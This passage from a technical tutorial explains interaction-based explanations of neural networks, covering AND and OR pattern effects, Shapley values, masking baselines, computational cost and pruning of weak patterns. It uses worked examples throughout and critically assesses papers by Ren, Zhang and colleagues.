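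The proof also doesn't depend on any property of neural networks. We could roll a die eight times, write the results into the output column of the table, and get eight effects that match them perfectly. Correlations between the variables in the training data don't matter either, because the proof doesn't use the data. The theorem guarantees that converting outputs to effects loses no information, but Ren and colleagues claim too much when they argue that exact matching guarantees that the graph "encodes the same logic" as the network. 64 effects are no easier to understand than 64 outputs. The graph becomes a useful explanation if a few patterns account for nearly all of the output, which has to be tested by experiment.

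### Sharing the effects out: Shapley values

A common attribution score for a single variable is the Shapley value, which also comes from game theory and which SHAP estimates. The calculation starts with every variable masked and reveals them one at a time. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that variable is revealed, over all possible orders.

In the example, a comes first or second in four of the six orders and raises the output by 1 each time. In the other two orders, it comes last and raises the output from 2 to 6. The average increase is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 6 = 2.

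The pattern effects give a quicker route. As the variables arrive, each pattern adds its effect at the moment when its last member appears. In a random order, every member is equally likely to be the last, so on average each one receives an equal share of the effect. The Shapley value of a variable is therefore the sum of its shares in all the patterns that contain it:

φ_i = Σ_{S containing i} w_S / |S|.

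For the three variables, this gives:

- φ_a = 1 + 3/3 = 2
- φ_b = 2/2 + 3/3 = 2
- φ_c = 2/2 + 3/3 = 2

The scores add up to 6, as they should, but they make the three variables look interchangeable. In fact a has an effect by itself, while b and c do nothing unless both are present. Networks that work quite differently can have the same scores:

| Non-zero effects | Shapley values of a, b, c | Output with a masked | Output with b masked |
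|---|---|---|---|
| w_a = 1, w_bc = 2, w_abc = 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w_a = w_b = w_c = 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| w_abc = 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing only that each variable scored 2 is not enough to predict what masking one of them will do, but the prediction takes one addition if the pattern effects are known. The pattern effects cannot be recovered from the scores, because sharing them among the variables reduces up to seven numbers to three.

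Game theory also has scores for groups of variables, and Ren and colleagues show that two well-known ones redistribute the same effects. The Shapley interaction index treats a pair as a single player when dividing the effects of larger patterns. In the example, it gives bc a score of 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 and ab a score of 3/2 = 1.5, even though the pattern ab has no effect of its own. The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 scores only single variables and pairs, so it divides the effect of abc equally among its three pairs. It gives a alone 1, bc 3, and ab and ac 1 each. Both indices assign a nonzero score to ab, although a and b interact only when c is also present.

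### Patterns that need only one of their variables

AND patterns describe cooperation well but are awkward for describing redundancy. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so masking one may barely change the score. The sequence classifier that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested had inputs that were redundant in the same way.

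An OR pattern is on when at least one of its variables is present, and off only when all of them are masked:

C_S^OR = 1 − ∏_{i∈S} (1 − X_i).

To see what this saves, suppose that a network outputs 1 if any of the variables a, b and c is present, and 0 if none is. One OR pattern, abc, with an effect of 1 describes it completely. With AND patterns, the formula gives

- w_a = w_b = w_c = 1 − 0 = 1
- w_ab = w_ac = w_bc = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
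- w_abc = 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 1

All seven non-empty patterns are needed. With ten interchangeable words, there would be 1,023 patterns, still with effects of 1 or −1. The negative effects only keep the sum from counting the same evidence twice, but they can be misread as a sign that a and b work against each other.

The formula for OR effects follows from the one for AND effects. "All the variables in S are masked" is itself an AND condition, about absence instead of presence. We can therefore list the outputs by which variables are masked, compute Harsanyi dividends from that list, and call them d_S. By exact matching, the output in any state is the sum of d_S over the sets S that are completely masked. A non-empty set is completely masked exactly when its OR pattern is off, so we can replace "completely masked" by 1 − C_S^OR. Adding up the terms without C_S^OR gives the output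 of the fully masked state, which leaves

v(x_T) = v(none) + Σ_{S≠∅} (−d_S) · C_S^OR(x_T).

The effect of an OR pattern is thus −d_S, or written out,

w_S^OR = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(x_{N∖L}),

where N∖L means every variable except those in L. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also derives OR patterns as AND patterns with the masked and unmasked states swapped. Li and Zhang prove that these are the only effects that match every masked state using OR patterns alone.

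Any set of outputs therefore has two exact descriptions. For the worked example, the AND description has three non-zero effects. The OR description has seven:

| Pattern | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| OR effect | 4 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −5 | 3 |

For example, when only a is present, the OR patterns a, ab, ac and abc are on, and their effects sum to 4 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 1, as required. The OR effects of the single variables are the drops of 4, 5 and 5 we saw when masking each variable alone. Both rows are correct, but the AND row is much easier to read here, while the OR row is easier to read for the function that needs only one of its variables.

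### The combined model

A real network probably relies on cooperation in some places and redundancy in others. Current papers therefore use both kinds of pattern at once. In the form that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, and Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, give it, the model's output on a masked state x′ is

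h(x′) = b + Σ_S w_S^AND · C_S^AND(x′) + Σ_S w_S^OR · C_S^OR(x′).

The constant b takes over the job of the empty pattern. With everything masked, no other pattern is on, so for an exact match b must equal the fully masked output. Zhang and colleagues write the model without b, but they allow the empty set among the AND patterns, where it can play the same part. (The 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues also draws "And-Or graphs", but the "Or" there is the node at the top that adds up the AND patterns. It has nothing to do with OR patterns.)

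To find the effects, the analyst splits the network's output on each masked state into v = v_AND + v_OR. Applying the AND formula to v_AND and the OR formula to v_OR gives effects that rebuild each part up to a constant, which b supplies. Lou and colleagues prove that the sum h then matches the network on every masked state, whichever split the analyst chooses. In practice, Zhang and colleagues require only that h stay within a small tolerance of v.

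Lou and colleagues interpret AND patterns as words that act together and OR patterns as redundant or substitutable evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a language model completes a text about electromagnetic induction, and the AND pattern of "create", "magnetic" and "around" adds 1.88 to the score for "conductors" as the next word. The score is the log odds, so this multiplies the odds of that word by e^1.88, or about 6.6, if everything else is unchanged. Lou and colleagues report an OR pattern in which "fly", "airspace" or both lower the score for "rules" by 0.53, which multiplies its odds by about 0.6.

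Adding OR patterns costs the model its uniqueness. With n variables there are 2ⁿ outputs to match, but the combined model has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 adjustable numbers. With ten variables, that is 2,047 numbers for 1,024 outputs. Some of the freedom is harmless. An OR pattern with a single variable is on exactly when the AND pattern with that variable is on, so the label makes no difference. But Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give a case where the choice matters:

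f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅),

where each x is 0 or 1. We can describe f with three AND patterns and one OR pattern. Or we can replace "x₄ or x₅" with x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ and describe it with six AND patterns. Nothing in the outputs favors one description over the other.

The usual method is to choose the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects. For the OR function of three variables, this sum is 1 with the OR pattern and 7 with the AND patterns. For the worked example, it is 6 with the AND patterns and 28 with the OR patterns. No mixture of AND and OR patterns can have a sum below 6 in the worked example, because every non-empty pattern is on when the input is complete, and their effects must then add up to 6.

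In practice, this preference does not always lead to the same patterns. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on one sentence with a sentiment network, a version of the language model BERT. They kept the network, sentence and baseline values the same but started from different initial splits. Only 21% of the 100 strongest patterns of each kind were the same in both runs. This is a weakness, because a pattern from a single run may depend as much on the initial split as on the network.

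### A different graph for each input

These patterns are specific to one input. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a cat partly by its head. The patches covering the head form a pattern with a large effect in the cat photograph, but in a photograph of a bus the patches in the same positions show something else, and their joint effect is probably close to zero. The variable X_i records only whether the i-th part of this input is present. For another input, X_i refers to different content, so the analyst has to run the network on a new set of masked states and compute a new graph.

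Although the formula for Y is a weighted sum, it does not turn the network into a single linear model, because the effects of the patterns change with the input. A bag-of-words model, by contrast, is linear and scores a text by adding a fixed weight for each word, whatever the order. In the product of two numbers, the effect of the pattern ab grew from 3 to 98 although only b had changed. Similarly, "it was easy to take the money" contains all three words of "take it easy", but a good language model should not give them the effect of the phrase. Ren and colleagues give a different reason, that different inputs activate different sets of patterns. This is not quite enough on its own, since a model with one fixed weight for every phrase would also activate different phrases in different texts.

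Even for a single input, the sum is linear only in the triggering states. As a function of which words are present, it contains products such as 3 X_a X_b X_c, which represent words that act together.

The graph also covers only the 64 masked versions of its input. It gives the network's output if someone removes "easy" from the sentence, but not if someone replaces "easy" with "seriously". Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR patterns are not the only way to represent what a network has learned, and describe their method as projecting the network's inference patterns onto this form.

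## Choosing the input variables and what stands for their absence

Before computing pattern effects, one must decide how to divide the input into variables and what to put in place of a masked one. Both decisions affect which patterns appear and how strong they are. Exact matching holds whatever the choices, so it cannot be used to detect bad ones.

### Dividing the input

The natural input variables for a table are its columns. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren and colleagues explain networks trained on census data with 12 columns and credit data with 20.

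Choosing variables takes more thought for text, because language models differ in how they split words into tokens. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares 50 models, so it uses whole words as variables. In its multiple-choice questions, the variables are the words of the question and of the options. The template around them, such as "Answers:" and the option letters, stays in every masked state.

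Long texts have too many words to mask in every combination. In one example from the same paper, a model has to pick out the bald characters from a list of eight in *The X-Files*. The instruction has 30 words, which would give about a billion masked states. The researchers never mask words such as "from" and "the", and they treat phrases such as "bald or balding" and "Walter Skinner" as single variables. That leaves 13 variables and 8,192 masked states.

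In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues use about ten variables per input. For language models, they pick ten words or phrases from each prompt by hand. For photographs, they divide an early feature map, the grid of numbers that one of the first layers computes from the image, into 25 blocks (5 × 5). They choose the ten blocks with the highest average activation and never mask the other 15. Using ten variables requires 1,024 runs of the network per image, compared with about 34 million for all 25.

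They also annotate nine parts of each face, such as the nose, chin and hair, and nine parts of motorbikes represented as points in space. Annotation is slow, but it gives a variable the same meaning in every input, whereas a fixed block of a grid may show a nose in one photograph and a wall in the next.

### How grouping changes the patterns

In the worked example of the previous section, other ways of dividing the input give other patterns:

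| Units that the analyst can mask | Non-zero effects |
|---|---|
| a, b and c separately | a: 1; bc: 2; abc: 3 |
| a; b and c as one unit | a: 1; the unit bc: 2; both units: 3 |
| a and b as one unit; c | the unit ab: 1; both units: 5 |
| b and c separately; a always present | constant: 1; bc: 5 |

In the third row, the old patterns bc and abc both need the units ab and c. They always switch on together, so the table shows only their sum, 2 + 3 = 5. In general, the effect of a pattern of groups is the sum of the effects of all the old patterns that contain variables from each of those groups and no others. A pattern's order, the number of variables in it, therefore depends on the units. For example, the pattern bc has order 2 in the first row and order 1 in the second.

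Effects of opposite signs can cancel in such a sum. Suppose "boring" and "disappointing" each lower a review's score by 1, and the two together also lower it by 1. The AND effects are −1 for each word and +1 for the pair. If we merge the two words into one variable, its effect is −1, and we can no longer see that either word alone would lower the score by that much.

Merging words such as "Walter" and "Skinner" into one variable also prevents the analysis from showing whether the network treats them as belonging together. Picking phrases by hand is a reasonable way to save computation, but it assumes that the network treats each phrase as a unit.

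Variables that are never masked have a similar effect. In the last row, keeping a present raises the effect of bc from 2 to 5, because the effect of the pattern abc is added to it. In the photographs of Zhang and colleagues, 15 of the 25 blocks remain visible in the "fully masked" state. The patterns therefore describe what the ten chosen blocks contribute when the other 15 are visible. A block that produces a strong response in an early layer may not matter for the class, so an important pattern may lie among the blocks that were never masked.

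### What a masked variable becomes

A network can't run with a number missing, so a masked variable must take some value. Ren and colleagues use their example of the bird's head to show two ways that value can fail. If masking only blurs the forehead, the network may still partly recognize the head, and the formula will attribute the remaining score to the eyes and beak alone. If masking paints the forehead, eyes and beak black, the black patches may form a line that the network reacts to, creating a pattern that was never in the photograph.

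Every common method has one of these weaknesses or both:

| What replaces the masked variable | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Zero | Adds black patches and edges to images |
| The variable's mean over the dataset | Adds grey patches and edges to images |
| A blurred version of the image | Leaves in rough shapes and colors |
| Values drawn from other inputs (marginal distribution) | Creates combinations that never occur |
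| Values likely given the variables kept (conditional distribution) | Lets the kept variables reveal the masked ones; costly to model |
| A baseline embedding or special token in text | May have a meaning of its own for the model |
| A baseline vector in an early feature map | Leaves traces of the masked patch in neighboring features |

A constant baseline such as zero also causes a problem when a variable's actual value equals it, because masking the variable then changes nothing. Every AND pattern that contains the variable has an effect of exactly zero. With a baseline of zero, an applicant's capital gain of zero could never contribute to an explanation, even if the network counts it against the applicant.

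The two methods that draw values run the network many times and average the outputs. Conditional draws keep the inputs realistic, but they mix correlations in the data into the description of the network. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the output equals x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Conditional draws give x₂ an effect of 1/2 at the input (1, 1), although the function never uses x₂. Marginal draws correctly give it an effect of 0, but they feed the function pairs such as (0, 1) that never occur in the data.

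For text, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* replaces each masked word with what it calls a mask token, and asserts that this removes the word's meaning without introducing artifacts. This is doubtful, because the mask token is each model's token for unknown words or, if it has none, its padding token, which normally fills empty space in a batch of texts. In many of the Qwen models, the padding token also marks the end of a text, and such a marker in the middle of a sentence could well affect the model's output. The token also differs within pairs of models that the paper compares, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B, so some of the measured difference between those versions may come from the masks.

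Zhang and colleagues replace a phrase with a baseline embedding, a list of numbers like those the model uses to represent tokens. For photographs, they overwrite the chosen block of the feature map with one fixed vector, which avoids painting a grey square onto the picture. However, each position in a feature map already combines information from nearby pixels, so features just outside the block can still reflect what was inside it. For the motorbikes, they move all the points of a masked part to the center of the object, which removes the part's shape but adds a cluster of points where there was none.

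### One pattern explained as four

Ren and colleagues use a small function to show what a badly chosen baseline does:

f(x_p, x_q) = w (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), at the input x_p = 3, x_q = 4.

The output is w · 1 · 1 = w. Suppose the baseline values are 2 for x_p and 3 for x_q. Masking either variable then makes one factor zero, so the output is 0 unless both variables are present. The only pattern is pq, with an effect of w, and each variable's Shapley value is 0.5w.

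Now let both baseline values be 1:

| Variables present | Output | Effect of the pattern made of exactly these variables |
|---|---|---|
| none | w · (−1) · (−2) = 2w | 2w |
| p | w · 1 · (−2) = −2w | −2w − 2w = −4w |
| q | w · (−1) · 1 = −w | −w − 2w = −3w |
| p, q | w · 1 · 1 = w | w + 2w + w + 2w = 6w |

The effects still add up to w, as exact matching requires, but there are four of them, and the largest is six times the output. The Shapley values become −4w + 3w = −w for p and −3w + 3w = 0 for q. As a result, p now appears to reduce the output and q appears to have no effect.

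Multiplying out shows where the extra patterns come from. If b is the baseline of x_p, then

x_p − 2 = (x_p − b) + (b − 2).

Masking x_p removes the first part and leaves the second. The second part is zero with the right baseline, b = 2, but a wrong baseline splits the factor in two. The example has two split factors, so their product has 2 · 2 = 4 terms, which are the four effects in the table.

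The same argument shows that, in general, m wrong baselines can produce up to 2^m patterns for a function that is a single product of this kind. Each pattern contains all the variables with correct baselines and some subset of the others. If five variables form one pattern and all five baselines are wrong, there can be 32 patterns: the constant, five single variables, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the original set of five. Wrong baselines tend to make a network that combines many variables look as if it used many small combinations.

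Ren and colleagues call the baselines (1, 1) "incorrect", which assumes a particular definition of absence. The four effects correctly describe the change in output from 2w at (1, 1) to w at (3, 4), and the Shapley values of −w and 0 add up to that change. The effects are wrong only if absence should mean that the pattern is switched off. That requirement is sensible for a function whose formula we can read, but nobody can read the values 2 and 3 off a real network.

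### Measuring what a mask leaves in and adds

Ren and colleagues compare five masking methods on real images, using 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small color photographs from CIFAR-10. They divide each image into 8 × 8 cells, mask a random selection of the cells and add up the absolute effects of the patterns in the masked image. They then subtract the same sum for an image of white noise and divide the difference by the sum for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed most of the original effects and created few new ones.

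| Masking method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The ratio for zero on MNIST is above 1, so the masked digits had stronger total effects than the intact ones, even after subtracting the noise. No simple method works well on every dataset. For example, the mean comes second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10.

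Subtracting the noise level is reasonable, because another test found that the average strength of an effect was 5.53 in a normal image and only 0.23 in white noise. But the ratio has weaknesses. It can't distinguish effects that masking failed to remove from effects that masking created. Zero is also not the ideal value, since only some of the cells are masked and patterns among the unmasked cells should remain. A mask that stopped the network from responding to anything would also score well. The learned values have an advantage over the rest, because they are trained to reduce pattern effects, which is close to what the ratio measures.

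### Learning the baseline values

Ren and colleagues define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest strong patterns across a set of inputs. Counting all the patterns takes too long, so they penalize small patterns instead, because, by the theorem, wrong baselines break large patterns into small ones.

The method does this without computing any patterns. Suppose m variables are present and we reveal one more. The output changes by the total effect of the patterns that contain the new variable and whose other variables are all already present. These patterns have at most m + 1 variables. The method therefore samples states in which few variables are present, measures how much the output changes when it reveals another, and adjusts the baseline values to make these changes small. The network's weights stay fixed. The largest m is 20% of the variables for images and half for tables.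 Learning the baseline values on one graphics card took about an hour for the census data and nearly four hours for CIFAR-10.

In the paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues use a more direct version that minimizes the sum of absolute pattern effects. They start each baseline value at the variable's mean and let it move only a short distance. They call this the "safest" way to get a simpler graph, because exact matching holds for any baseline.

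The paper on absence states tests the method on 100 artificial functions with inputs of 0 or 1. The learned values were correct for 98% to 99% of the variables. However, the standard was lenient, because a value counted as correct if it was less than 0.5 from the true one, and guessing 0 or 1 at random would achieve that half the time. On a set of functions from earlier work, 87% to 92% of the values were correct.

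For the census network, the learned baselines gave occupation more influence than marital status. Ren and colleagues find this "somewhat consistent with our life experience". This is weak support for the baselines, because the explanation should show what the network uses, and a network may well rely on marital status where a sensible person would not.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a network was trained only on whole photographs, its output for one with half the patches replaced may tell us little about how it handles real ones. With ten variables, 638 of the 1,024 masked states hide at least half of the variables, and only 11 hide one or none. The simplest AND patterns depend entirely on the least natural inputs, because the AND effect of a single variable compares the fully masked input with one in which only that variable is present. The OR effect of a single variable compares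 the full input with one in which only that variable is missing, so the problem affects it much less. Leaving part of the input permanently visible, as Zhang and colleagues do with photographs, also helps.

Work outside this line of research confirms the problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how masked inputs systematically distort predictions, so that a model misclassifies inputs that still contain the relevant features. One can measure the distortion by masking features at random across a dataset and checking whether the distribution of predictions shifts. If masking only removed information, it should not push predictions toward particular classes. The paper also cites research from 2022 in which importance scores from strongly affected models failed standard tests, such as removing the features with the highest scores.

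*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a simpler model to a network's outputs on masked states and uses it to estimate Shapley values and pairwise interactions. The paper compares three baselines on molecules represented as graphs with up to 20 atoms: the average of the molecule's atom features, all zeros and all ones. With all ones, the outputs varied about 30 times as much across masked states as with the average, so most of that variation must have come from the mask itself. The estimated Shapley values stayed close to the exact ones under every baseline, with a cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) of at least 0.976. For pairwise interactions, the similarity was about 0.87 with the average or zeros but 0.72 with ones. These figures measure how well the method recovers the exact values under each baseline, not whether the baselines agree with each other. They still suggest that an unsuitable mask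 harms estimates of joint effects more than scores for single variables.

Ren and colleagues reply that an input which looks strange to us need not be strange to the network, because networks differ in what they respond to. They would judge a baseline by whether it sets off new patterns. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects grey squares on sight. The outputs on masked states are also real outputs of the network, so the graph describes them correctly. But Ren and colleagues' ratio can't separate what a patch contributes from the network's reaction to the mask, which is like the placebo effect in the drug trial. A practical check is to repeat the analysis with a very different baseline and distrust any pattern that disappears.

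### When simplicity is the goal and the evidence

Supporters of these explanations cite the small number of strong patterns as evidence that the network really works by a few combinations of input variables. This evidence is weaker if they learned the baseline values with the aim of making that number small. In the paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on both the network and the baseline values.

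Choosing baseline values only for simplicity can even favor an absurd answer. If the values learned for one input equal the input itself, masking changes nothing, every effect except the constant is zero, and the graph is as simple as possible. Something close to this happened in an experiment by Ren and colleagues. They started from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, and the learned baselines moved toward the unaltered images. For one network on MNIST, the distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43, although on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. They count this as a success, but the unaltered image of a digit still shows the digit, so it is a strange choice to represent the absence of the input variables.

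Baselines usually have too little freedom to copy each input, either because many inputs share the same baseline values or because those values must stay near the mean. If all rows of a ten-column table share one baseline, only ten numbers can be adjusted, while each row has 1,024 effects. That leaves far less room to manufacture a simple graph than a separate baseline for each input would, though some remains.

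The tests on artificial functions can't settle this, because they also define the truth by simplicity. Ren and colleagues note that 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) has two patterns as written, but three if we expand the bracket. They take the version with two as the truth, citing Occam's razor. Recovering that version shows that the method finds simple descriptions, as it was designed to. In another test, on decision trees built from MNIST, 96.8% of the Shapley values were correct with learned baselines and about 93% with other baselines. Under a slightly different splitting rule, all the methods scored between 90.8% and 90.9%.

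Two choices of baseline values can give equally simple graphs. Ren and colleagues give the function (a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2) + (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2) + f, in which a has two equally good baseline values, 0.5 and −0.5. The baseline values of the other variables are those that make their terms zero. With 0.5 for a, the patterns are abc, ade, de and f. With −0.5, they are abc, ade, bc and f. Both graphs have four patterns and match every output on their own masked states, but they differ in whether b and c have a joint effect when a is absent. An analyst who uses learned baselines should therefore also report the patterns under an ordinary baseline such as the mean, so that readers can see how much of the simplicity came from the learning.

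## Computing the patterns and keeping the few that matter

Once an analyst has chosen the input variables and their baseline values, computing an explanation takes four steps:

1. Run the network on all 2ⁿ masked states and record the outputs.
2. Transform the outputs into pattern effects.
3. Discard the patterns with small effects.
4. Report how much of the output the remaining patterns leave unexplained.

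Step 2 is cheap if we do the arithmetic in the right order. Applying the Harsanyi formula to each pattern separately means adding up 3ⁿ terms, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, mention a faster way that resembles the fast Fourier transform. It handles one variable at a time. For every state that contains the variable, it subtracts the current number for the same state without it. In the worked example with three variables:

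| | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network outputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After subtracting for a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After subtracting for b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After subtracting for c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The last row contains the pattern effects we found earlier. This takes n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, which is 12 here.

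Running the network costs far more. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, need 30 to 50 seconds to compute all the patterns for one input to a language model. If we assume that this is for ten variables and that the time grows in proportion to the number of masked states, the costs are:

| Variables | Masked states | Subtractions | Time per input |
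|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 30 to 50 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10.5 million | 9 to 14 hours |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 16.1 billion | 12 to 20 months |

Computing the patterns is much faster for small networks. Ren and colleagues needed 0.018 seconds per input for a five-layer network on the census data, about as long as for exact Shapley values, which use the same masked states. Each added variable still doubles the computation.

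### Removing weak patterns

With all 2ⁿ patterns, the graph matches every output exactly. Ren and colleagues want a graph with at most M patterns that still matches the outputs closely. They measure its error with a loss they call unfaithfulness:

unfaith(Ω) = Σ_T [ v(x_T) − Y_Ω(x_T) ]².

Here Ω is the set of patterns kept, Y_Ω is the output of the reduced graph, and the sum runs over all masked states. There are far too many possible sets Ω to try them all, so a greedy method removes one weak pattern at a time, choosing the one whose removal leaves the smallest loss.

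A pattern of order k is active in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ masked states. Removing it from the complete graph creates an error of w_S in each of those states, for a total loss of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ · w_S². In the worked example, the loss is 4 for a, 8 for bc and 9 for abc, so pattern a is removed first.

The loss therefore favors patterns of low order. With ten variables, a single-variable pattern is on in 512 states, while the pattern of all ten is on only in the complete input. The ten-variable pattern therefore needs an effect about 23 times as strong for its removal to cause the same loss. This preference makes sense if the aim is to predict the network's output on masked inputs, but it can remove a pattern that matters a lot for the input being explained. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule when they test how well a reduced model fits. They keep the 100 patterns with the largest absolute effects and add a constant,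 equal to the average error over all masked states, to compensate for the patterns they drop.

Refitting the remaining effects after each removal would reduce the loss further. If we drop abc from the worked example and keep the original effects of 1 for a and 2 for bc, the loss is 9. Least squares would change these effects to about 1.43 and 3.29 and cut the loss to 3.9. But the new effect of bc lies between the 2 that b and c jointly add when a is absent and the 5 they add when a is present, and it would change again if we dropped or restored another pattern.

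Ren and colleagues refuse to refit the effects because, they argue, freely optimized effects lack a clear meaning and the guarantees that game theory gives for Harsanyi dividends. Removing patterns also breaks one of these guarantees, since the remaining effects no longer add up to the output, but each remaining effect keeps its original definition.

### How much the remaining patterns explain

Ren and colleagues report the share explained as a ratio:

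R = Σ|w_S| / ( Σ|w_S| + |Δ| ), where Δ = v(x) − Σw_S.

Both sums cover only the patterns kept, and Δ is the part of the output those patterns leave unexplained. In the worked example, keeping bc and abc gives Δ = 6 − 5 = 1 and R = 5/6, or about 0.83. Keeping a and bc gives R = 3/6 = 0.5. To compare graphs before and after learning baseline values, Ren and colleagues use the smallest number of patterns that brings R above 70%.

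The ratio can be misleading because Δ is the net effect of everything removed. If we drop one pattern with an effect of 5 and another with an effect of −5, then Δ is zero and R is 1. The graph matches the network's output on the complete input, but it is wrong by 5 on any masked state that triggers only one of the two patterns. An analyst should therefore report the loss over the masked states alongside R.

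### Learning the split between AND and OR patterns

When the model includes OR patterns, step 2 becomes a search. Li and Zhang split the output on each masked state x_T into two parts:

- v_AND(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) + γ_T
- v_OR(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) − γ_T

Each masked state has its own number γ_T, which can take any value. The two parts always add up to the network's output, so changing γ_T only moves some of the output from one part to the other.

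The search usually starts with every γ_T at zero and adjusts them until the sum of the absolute effects stops falling. For example, a function might output 1 if at least one of three variables is present. At the start, the AND part and the OR part each contain half of this function. The AND part has seven effects of ½ or −½ and the OR part has one effect of ½, so the absolute effects sum to 4. Setting γ_T to −½ v(x_T) moves the whole function to the OR part, leaving a single effect of 1.

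Minimizing the total is much easier than minimizing the number of patterns. The total is a convex function of the γ_T, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But many different splits may have totals close to that minimum, which may be why Chen and colleagues found so little overlap between the strongest patterns from two runs on the same sentence.

This instability makes it hard to compare two networks, since their patterns may differ only because the searches ended at different splits. Li and colleagues address this by fitting both networks together and adding a penalty that is smaller when they share a pattern. If each network has one pattern with an effect of 1, the penalty totals 3 if the patterns match and 4 if they differ. This makes the comparison more stable but also favors shared patterns, so a high rate of sharing is weaker evidence than it would be if the analyst had fitted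 each network separately.

### Small errors in high-order effects

The effect of a pattern of order k combines 2ᵏ outputs, so it also combines their errors. Although the network is deterministic, its outputs contain "noise", meaning small variations that don't reflect any meaningful pattern, such as slight reactions to a mask. If each output is off by up to 0.01, a single-variable effect can be off by 0.02 and a tenth-order effect by about 10. If the errors are independent and typically about 0.01, they partly cancel, but the tenth-order effect is still typically off by about 0.32.

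Disturbing even one output can change many effects. With ten variables and only AND patterns, raising the output of the fully masked state by 0.1 changes all 1,024 effects by 0.1, raising those of even-order patterns and lowering those of odd-order patterns. To match the outputs exactly, the graph must then reproduce the disturbance with hundreds of small effects that nearly cancel.

Li and Zhang handle this by giving up exact matching. They let the search adjust each output slightly before splitting it, as long as the adjustment stays within a tolerance. The papers set the tolerance as a share of the difference between the outputs on the complete and fully masked inputs:

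| Source | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | 5% |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2% of the average difference across inputs |

Using the average gives every input the same absolute tolerance, which is loose for an input whose output barely changes under masking.

The search chooses the adjustments that reduce the total most, without identifying which variations are noise. Even a small tolerance on outputs can allow large changes in the patterns, because the arithmetic that amplifies errors also amplifies these adjustments. With ten variables and a tolerance of 2%, the adjustments could in principle change the highest-order AND effect by about 20 times the difference between the complete and fully masked outputs. The search would rarely make such a large change, because it would disturb many other effects.

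### Merging patterns that share members

Even a few dozen patterns can be hard to read if the same variables keep appearing together. Ren and colleagues simplify the causal graph by turning it into an And-Or graph. In their example, the pattern {x₄, x₅, x₆} has an effect of 2, and x₅ and x₆ also appear together in other patterns. They add a node β = x₅ · x₆, which is on only when both variables are present, and rewrite the pattern as {x₄, β}. The rewritten pattern is on in the same masked states as before, and its effect is still 2.

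The method decides which groups get a node using the minimum description length principle, which selects the description that takes the fewest bits. An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so frequently used items get short codes. Here, an item's probability is proportional to the total strength of the patterns that contain it directly.

Suppose the only other pattern is {x₁, x₅, x₆}, also with an effect of 2. Without β, the probabilities are 1/6 for x₁ and x₄ and 1/3 for x₅ and x₆, so each pattern takes 2.58 + 1.58 + 1.58 ≈ 5.75 bits. With β, they are 1/4 for x₁ and x₄ and 1/2 for β, so each pattern takes 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The full measure adds a term for the complexity of the set of items, which also falls here. The method keeps adding the group that saves the most bits per variable, and stops when no group saves any bits or when the best group appears in only one pattern.

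The formula does not count the information needed to define β as x₅ and x₆. Without the rule that several patterns must share a group, the method could therefore give each pattern its own node and count that as a simplification. β is a way of organizing the explanation, and its presence in the graph is not evidence that the network computes "x₅ and x₆" as an intermediate step.

### Inputs with many variables

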